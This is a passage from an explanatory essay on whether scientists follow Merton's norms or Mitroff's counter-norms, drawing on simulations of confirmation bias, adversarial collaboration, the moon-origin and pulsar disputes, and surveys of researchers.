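Ambition can also divide the work. According to University of Washington's *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013), a set of lecture slides, the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that scientists who want fame may serve science better than scientists who want only the truth. The less crowded hypothesis offers them a larger share of the credit. In the example, with ten people on A sharing credit equally, ambition is not quite enough to make anyone switch, because each can expect 0.062 of a discovery and someone working alone on B could expect only 0.060.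 With twenty people on A, the share would fall to 0.035, and ambitious scientists would start to move to B.

### Simulated communities

The odds are fixed in this arithmetic, but real scientists revise them as results come in. Philosophers have studied this with computer simulations, and some of their results favour a degree of stubbornness.

In *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, Gabriel and O'Connor (2026) simulated groups choosing between two options, one of which succeeds 50% of the time and the other 49.9%. In each round, every agent picks the option it currently rates higher, tries it 1,000 times and shares the results with everyone. The success rate in 1,000 trials typically differs from the true rate by about 1.6 percentage points, sixteen times the difference between the options, so early results are often misleading. An unbiased group can abandon the better option after a run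 of bad luck, and once nobody is testing it, no new data can bring the group back.

Gabriel and O'Connor then added confirmation bias, the tendency to trust evidence that fits one's existing beliefs. An agent accepts a colleague's batch of results with probability λᵗ, where λ is how probable the agent considered that exact result and t is the strength of the bias. If λ is 0.1, for example, the agent accepts the batch 100% of the time when t is 0, 56% when t is 0.25, and 32% when t is 0.5. Agents always accept their own results.

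As t rose from 0 to 0.75, groups became more likely to settle on the better option, though they took longer. Agents who favoured that option kept producing data about it despite the bad luck. But in a version where agents rejected unlikely results outright, some groups split permanently and stopped learning. Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk also found a benefit for groups in *Moderate confirmation bias enhances collective decision-making*, using a model in which agents learn from one another's actions and rewards.

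These results are the best support that Mitroff's view has received, but they support only part of it. The agents in Gabriel and O'Connor's model never exaggerate or withhold anything, so the results don't justify biased reporting. The agents also never test the option they think is worse. A group that kept two members testing the less popular option would avoid the trap without any bias. Armstrong recommended roughly this arrangement.

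Part of the benefit may come from limiting information rather than from bias. In 1,000 trials, any exact number of successes is improbable, and the most likely number has a probability of only about 0.025 for an agent with plenty of data. With t at 0.5, that agent would accept even the result it most expected only about one time in six. The agents therefore ignore most of what their colleagues send, whether or not it supports their views. Kevin Zollman, who studied similar models in 2010, found that restricting information can by itself keep a group from settling too early. He also found that stubbornness helps, but warned in a passage quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity* that the two together "make the diversity too stable".

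Models with other assumptions give different results. *An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry* (2016) represents theories as linked arguments that rivals can attack. In this model, groups that shared no information did worst, and sharing more helped both reliable and biased groups. Gabriel and O'Connor leave open whether their own result applies to real groups.

### Rivals who design a test together

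Opposing scientists can also keep their commitments but agree in advance on an experiment and on which results would count against whom. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized this format, called adversarial collaboration. Dutilh Novaes (2020), in *Who's Afraid of Adversariality?*, argues that how adversarial an argument should be depends on how far the parties' interests already conflict. Rival theorists both want to win, but before the data arrive they also share an interest in a test that the loser cannot easily dismiss.

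The Cogitate Consortium published one of the largest of these tests in 2025. Proponents of two theories of consciousness, global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory, committed to conflicting predictions, and laboratories without a stake in either theory recorded brain activity in 256 people. The results contradicted important predictions of both theories. Proponents still defended their theories, much as Mitroff would have expected, but they could not choose which findings were published. One project is not enough to show that the format settles disputes faster than ordinary rivalry does. But the format combines Mitroff's partisans with Armstrong's multiple hypotheses, which suggests that the two men's positions were closer than their quarrel made them seem.

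### The moon's fourth hypothesis

In 1975, William Hartmann and Donald Davis proposed the giant-impact hypothesis, which eventually replaced the three older accounts of the moon's origin. Alastair Cameron and William Ward developed a similar idea independently and published it the next year. The hypothesis explained the moon's shortage of iron, because the debris that formed the moon came mostly from rocky outer layers while the striking body's iron core sank into the Earth. A glancing blow could also account for the rotational momentum of the Earth and moon. The idea attracted little attention for several years, but it quickly became the leading account after a conference in Hawaii in 1984.

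Mitroff's defenders can point out that partisans had spent decades exposing the faults in one another's theories of the Moon's origin. By 1975, scientists knew that a successful theory had to explain the Moon's shortage of iron and the angular momentum of the Earth-Moon system, without relying on an improbable capture. But scientists can find faults in a theory without favoring a rival one, so neutral scientists might have identified the same requirements.

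The history gives less support to dogged belief. The best defence of such stubbornness is that it can keep a good theory alive through a bad period, as the philosopher Miriam Solomon has argued bias did for continental drift. The stubborn moon scientists, however, defended theories that most specialists eventually dropped. Their disagreement may still have helped by keeping the question open. If the field had united behind the capture theory in 1970, Hartmann and Davis might have had less reason to look for a fourth answer. But a less committed field might also have taken up their answer well before 1984.

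## Are the counter-norms really norms?

Even if partisanship helped lunar science, it could still have been a useful habit rather than a norm. Mitroff claimed that the counter-norms are standards that scientists hold one another to. A common behaviour is a norm only if members of the group think it right, expect it of one another and object when it is missing. Many scientists probably cite papers they have only skimmed, for example, but this is not a norm, because nobody objects when a colleague reads the whole paper. Merton described the norms of science as "held to be binding", and the counter-norms would have to be binding in the same way.

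The hardest condition for the counter-norms to meet is that people object when someone breaks them. If organized dogmatism is a norm, colleagues should think less of a geochemist who drops her theory at the first contrary result. If solitariness is a norm, they should criticize a laboratory that announces a surprising age for a moon rock before repeating the measurement. Scientists do criticize premature announcements, but that may only show that they value organized skepticism.

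It also matters whether scientists think they must do something or only that they may. Someone who says it is fine to keep a result private for a few months is giving permission, which is weaker than a norm. Some of the moon scientists went further and said that science needs commitment, but Scientist B exempted experimentalists, so for experimentalists he treated commitment as permitted at most.

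### Rival norms or broken rules?

The best evidence for Mitroff's view is that his interviewees defended commitment and bias, arguing that science would suffer without them. People who are excusing a lapse don't usually recommend it to others. Even Mulkay, who rejected Mitroff's conclusion, accepted that scientists use both sets of standards to judge colleagues and prescribe how they should behave. Ambivalence would also explain why scientists who laughed at the idea of an unbiased observer still rated themselves as impartial.

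Merton's defenders can reply that his four norms are the real ones and that the counter-norms only describe deviance from them. People often break rules they accept, excuse themselves, and resent others who do the same. Braxton (1993) states Merton's norms partly as prohibitions, under which secrecy is forbidden and scientists scorn anyone who fails to give credit. Hillmert, writing mainly about the social sciences, argues that scholars have never fully put Merton's principles into practice but increasingly accept them as points of reference.

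There is also some evidence of the resentment. For *The Perverse Effects of Competition on Scientists' Work and Relationships*, Anderson, Ronning and colleagues (2007) held focus groups with 51 early- and mid-career scientists. The participants said competition contributes to strategic game-playing and a decline in open sharing, which the researchers called a "dark side" of science. If secrecy were a duty, more of them would probably have approved of it.

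Scientists usually have to explain why they are withholding data but rarely have to explain why they are sharing them promptly, which suggests that sharing is the rule and delay is an exception. Mitroff's defenders could answer that colleagues often accept the explanation. But then scientists may have one norm with a condition, such as "share your results once you have checked them".

If scientists shared one conditional norm, they would mostly agree about whether a particular delay was proper once they knew the facts, whereas if they held two rival norms, they could still disagree.

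### The pulsar dispute

Mulkay described a dispute of this kind. In 1968, radio astronomers at Cambridge published the first paper on pulsars, which are stars that emit regular pulses of radio waves. Members of competing groups accused them of secrecy, saying they had waited too long to publish and had included too little data for others to follow up. The critics also thought the Cambridge group should have told neighbouring laboratories earlier, and that its silence had deprived it of useful advice and slowed the field.

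The Cambridge astronomers replied that scientists may withhold information that would let others reach results before them, and that they had needed time to check their findings. They wanted the discovery to improve their group's reputation and its chances of funding. They also cited a research student's right to her first achievement and the risk that newspapers would misrepresent the discovery. Some participants denied that there had been any undue delay.

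Mulkay concluded that both the norms and the counter-norms are stock phrases that scientists choose to suit their interests. The astronomers who wanted the data appealed to common ownership, while those who had them appealed to their right to control them. The Cambridge group got its way because it held the information. Six years later, two of its members, but not the student, Jocelyn Bell, received a Nobel Prize based partly on the discovery.

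The prize illustrates Mulkay's main argument against both Merton and Mitroff. He held that a norm is institutionalized, or built into how a community works, only if people gain rewards by conforming to it. Scientists gain recognition mainly through published papers, and the impersonal style of a paper hides whether its authors were secretive or open, detached or stubborn. Colleagues hear about such things informally, but because they use both sets of standards, their judgments tend to cancel out. A scientist who refused to use a good result because she disapproved of its author would also harm her own work. Mulkay cited research by the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole, who found that the perceived quality of scientists' work mattered most for their rewards.

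This is a strict test of what counts as a norm. A group can enforce a norm by reproaching people who break it, without giving prizes to those who obey it, and the Cambridge astronomers received plenty of reproach. Universalism also requires, roughly, that scientists reward a discovery whatever they think of the discoverer.

Mulkay anticipated the point about universalism. He noted that sex, race and class restrict who enters science, and argued that judging work by "universalistic" criteria means little more than applying a field's own technical standards, so the concept adds nothing. But a field can have technical standards and still refuse to apply them to some people's work, which is what the government Merton was writing about wanted scientists to do.

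Another difficulty with Mulkay's view of the pulsar dispute is that a justification is useful only if the people who hear it recognize it as a reason. The Cambridge astronomers could appeal to the need for checking and to a student's claim because other scientists already thought these things mattered. The dispute is good evidence that the norms do not settle particular cases and that interests influence which norm people mention, but it does not show that the norms are only rhetoric.

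### Norms as an ideology for outsiders

Mulkay also tried to explain why the public knows Merton's norms so much better than the counter-norms. He argued that leading scientists had presented Merton's norms, the flattering half of their vocabulary, to outsiders because doing so supported their claim to public money without outside control. In this sense these norms are an ideology, a selective picture that serves the interests of those who promote it.

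His evidence came mostly from histories of American science. According to the historian George Daniels, scientists in the 1870s increasingly asked the public to value science for its own sake. They also argued that only qualified scientists could apply science's impersonal standards, so laypeople should not direct research. Daniel Greenberg described how, after the Second World War, scientists wrote most of the rules for spending federal research money.

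Ronald Tobey studied a campaign after the First World War in which prominent scientists presented science as the model for democracy. The physicist Robert Millikan credited scientists with modesty, honesty and altruism, among other virtues. Mulkay found a similar campaign in Britain, where the journal *Nature* tried to convince politicians and administrators between 1915 and 1939 that scientific training instils valuable qualities.

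Some of this image reached the public. When the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Rhoda Métraux asked American high-school students about scientists, the students described patient, open-minded people who worked for truth and the benefit of mankind. Mulkay acknowledged having no direct evidence that scientists had created this image.

The histories make a good case that the norms were politically useful. But scientists can believe in a norm that also benefits them. A physicist who assures a senator that science is impartial may be just as angry as anyone when a referee rejects her paper out of spite.

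Mitroff's interviews are also hard to reconcile with the idea that scientists invoke the official norms only for outsiders. He was an outsider, from a business school, and the moon scientists told him at length about bias and secrecy. Mulkay could reply that the scientists had little reason to flatter science because they spoke anonymously to someone who did not control their funding. They may present more of the public image when answering a questionnaire from a university.

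### Who subscribes to the norms?

Mulkay wrote in 1976 that no survey had found a strong general commitment to Merton's norms, but later surveys did. These surveys often measure subscription, which is a respondent's agreement that scientists ought to follow a norm, whether or not scientists follow it in practice. On the deviance account, subscription should be high for the norms and low for the counter-norms, even if scientists often break the norms. For Mitroff to be right, many people must subscribe to both. If Mulkay is right, subscription should be weak evidence of conduct.

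In *Normative dissonance in science* (2007), Melissa Anderson, Brian Martinson and Raymond De Vries reported one of the largest early surveys, of 3,247 early- and mid-career scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Most subscribed to the norms, but on average respondents thought other scientists followed the counter-norms more than the norms. The gap between ideals and behaviour was particularly large when they described other people.

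A 2010 paper by Anderson and others, also about scientists with NIH funding, directly compared subscription to the norms and the counter-norms. Bray and von Storch (2014), in *The Normative Orientations of Climate Scientists*, quote its conclusion that subscription to the counter-norms was "much lower than for norms". Together, the two results fit the view that the counter-norms describe deviance better than the view that they are rival norms, because scientists endorse openness but see a great deal of secrecy.

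Gilmore (2024), in *Adherence to norms and counter-norms*, describes a smaller study with similar results. Kardash and Edwards asked 63 undergraduate science interns and their faculty mentors to rate Merton's norms and Mitroff's counter-norms, both as ideals and as descriptions of real behaviour. The mentors, too, thought that real scientists followed the counter-norms more. They rated Merton's norms higher as ideals than the interns did, but the two groups generally gave the counter-norms similar ratings as ideals. If scientists learned the counter-norms as professional duties, one would expect the mentors to endorse those more strongly than the interns did, too. The mentors may also have been better at recognizing the respectable answer.

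When scientists report on their colleagues' conduct, they may exaggerate how bad it is, because they tend to think well of themselves. Neuroscience News reports a survey of more than 11,000 researchers in which 44% said they followed good research practice better than most others did, and only 1% said they did worse.

Low average subscription to the counter-norms does not refute Mitroff either. Suppose 90% of scientists subscribe to open sharing and 30% to secrecy. Since these add up to 120%, at least 20% must subscribe to both. To measure ambivalence, researchers would have to report how many people endorse both the norm and the counter-norm in each pair, because group averages don't show this.

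### What the questions asked

Much depends on the wording. NPTEL's *Organisation of Production of Scientific Knowledge and Professionalisation of Science*, an Indian course module, gives definitions that appear to come from Anderson's surveys. Three of its counter-norms differ noticeably from Mitroff's:

| Counter-norm | Mitroff's version | Survey-style version |
|---|---|---|
| Particularism | A scientist's social and psychological characteristics matter in judging a claim | Scientists judge new knowledge by the reputation and past productivity of the person or group |
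| Interestedness | Scientists should serve a narrow group, such as their own specialty | Scientists compete with others in their field for funding and recognition |
| Organized dogmatism | Scientists should believe their own findings with utter conviction and doubt everyone else's | Scientists invest their careers in promoting their own most important work |

The survey version of particularism is milder than Mitroff's, since it leaves out such things as nationality. If scientists reject even this version, that counts strongly against his. The item on interestedness covers competition but not loyalty, so it hardly tests his claim. The item on dogmatism refers to "promoting" one's own work, which sounds like salesmanship, and it omits the moon scientists' reason for stubbornness, that new theories need defenders. A scientist could therefore reject this item and still accept their argument.

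The surveys also alter Merton's norms. In NPTEL's version, disinterestedness means that scientists want knowledge and not personal gain. Merton's norm did not cover private motives, so a scientist who admits to wanting a prize has not rejected it.

Other surveys cover habits. In 2008, Bruce Macfarlane and Ming Cheng published a web survey of 671 academics, mostly in Britain, which Gilmore also describes. They found strong support for common ownership, more limited support for universalism and the least for disinterestedness. But one of their statements was "I tend to be secretive about my research in progress", and the reason it gave was fear of losing a race to publish. Bray and von Storch report that 21% of the natural scientists agreed, and that 42% of all respondents linked their research to funding opportunities. Someone who agrees with either statement may regard the habit as a duty,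 a necessity or a fault.

Bray and von Storch surveyed climate scientists in 2013 and received 286 usable replies, a response rate of about 7%. They wanted to measure how climate scientists think they should behave, though several of their questions also concern what respondents do. Their questions on dogmatism cover topics such as the status of authors and pressure to agree with prominent colleagues, but not whether scientists should hold firmly to their own theories.

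Their questions on secrecy come closer to Mitroff's claim. Most respondents thought it unacceptable to hide information that might matter to other scientists. But when asked whether they had a right to keep initial findings secret until publication to get full credit, they gave answers across the whole seven-point scale. This gives Mitroff some support, because at least some scientists who condemned hiding information must also have defended a period of secrecy. However, the question was about a right, so it measured whether respondents thought secrecy was permissible. It gives no reason to think that scientists would criticize a colleague for sharing early.

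### Recent surveys and reported conduct

In *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture*, Brooker and Allum (2024) used a much larger sample. In a 2021 survey, 39,699 researchers, mostly in Europe, answered direct questions about what researchers should do. Most thought researchers should usually or always share new findings openly, consider all new evidence and publish whatever is scientifically sound.

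Support for disinterestedness was much weaker. A small majority thought that researchers should at least sometimes change their interests to get funding, and a larger majority thought that personal beliefs and values should at least sometimes influence intellectual work. Because respondents were approving of these behaviors and not merely admitting to them, their answers are probably the best survey evidence that scientists approve of something opposed to a Mertonian norm. However, they did not endorse quite what Mitroff described. Changing one's interests to get funding is different from serving one's specialty, and a researcher who studies malaria because she wants to save children is letting her values influence her work without being biased about the results.

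Brooker (2026), in *Why researchers cut corners*, analysed a follow-up survey of 3,050 researchers from late 2024. Respondents rated how often twenty statements, five for each Mertonian norm, should describe researchers in their field. On scales from 1 to 5, average support was 4.72 for organized skepticism, 4.08 for universalism and 3.98 for common ownership. Answers to the disinterestedness statements were too inconsistent to form a scale. The other three scales also had low reliabilities, between 0.48 and 0.59, where 1 is perfect consistency. People who agreed with one statement about a norm often had different views on another. The questions may be at fault, or the norms may be less unified than Merton's labels suggest.

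Brooker also asked about questionable research practices, such as leaving out citations to opposing findings. Researchers who supported the norms more strongly reported fewer of these practices. This counts against the view that the norms are only a vocabulary, but the link is weak. Support for organized skepticism that was one standard deviation higher went with questionable practices that were 0.15 standard deviations lower, or about 0.06 of a point on a five-point frequency scale. Researchers reported both their own values and their own conduct, so a wish to look good could account for some of the link.

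Brooker's survey had no separate scales for the counter-norms. Strong support for organized skepticism counts against Mitroff's view only if the same respondents reject dogmatism, and nobody asked them whether a scientist should defend her own theory against the odds.

### Different scientists, different answers

The interviews and the surveys may both be accurate for the people they covered. Mitroff interviewed elite scientists who all wanted the same moon rocks. The surveys mostly reached ordinary researchers across many fields, and the two from Anderson's team covered scientists with funding for health research. *Normative dissonance in science* found more counter-normative behaviour in fields that respondents considered competitive, and lunar science in 1970 was probably among the most competitive.

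Competition could reconcile the findings in two ways. An elite under intense competition might come to regard secrecy and stubbornness as duties, as Mitroff believed. Or competition might make people break Merton's norms more often and get better at defending themselves. The evidence from the focus groups somewhat favours the second explanation, because their members complained about what competition did to sharing. But they were early- and mid-career scientists, who may suffer more from other people's secrecy than the leaders of a field do.
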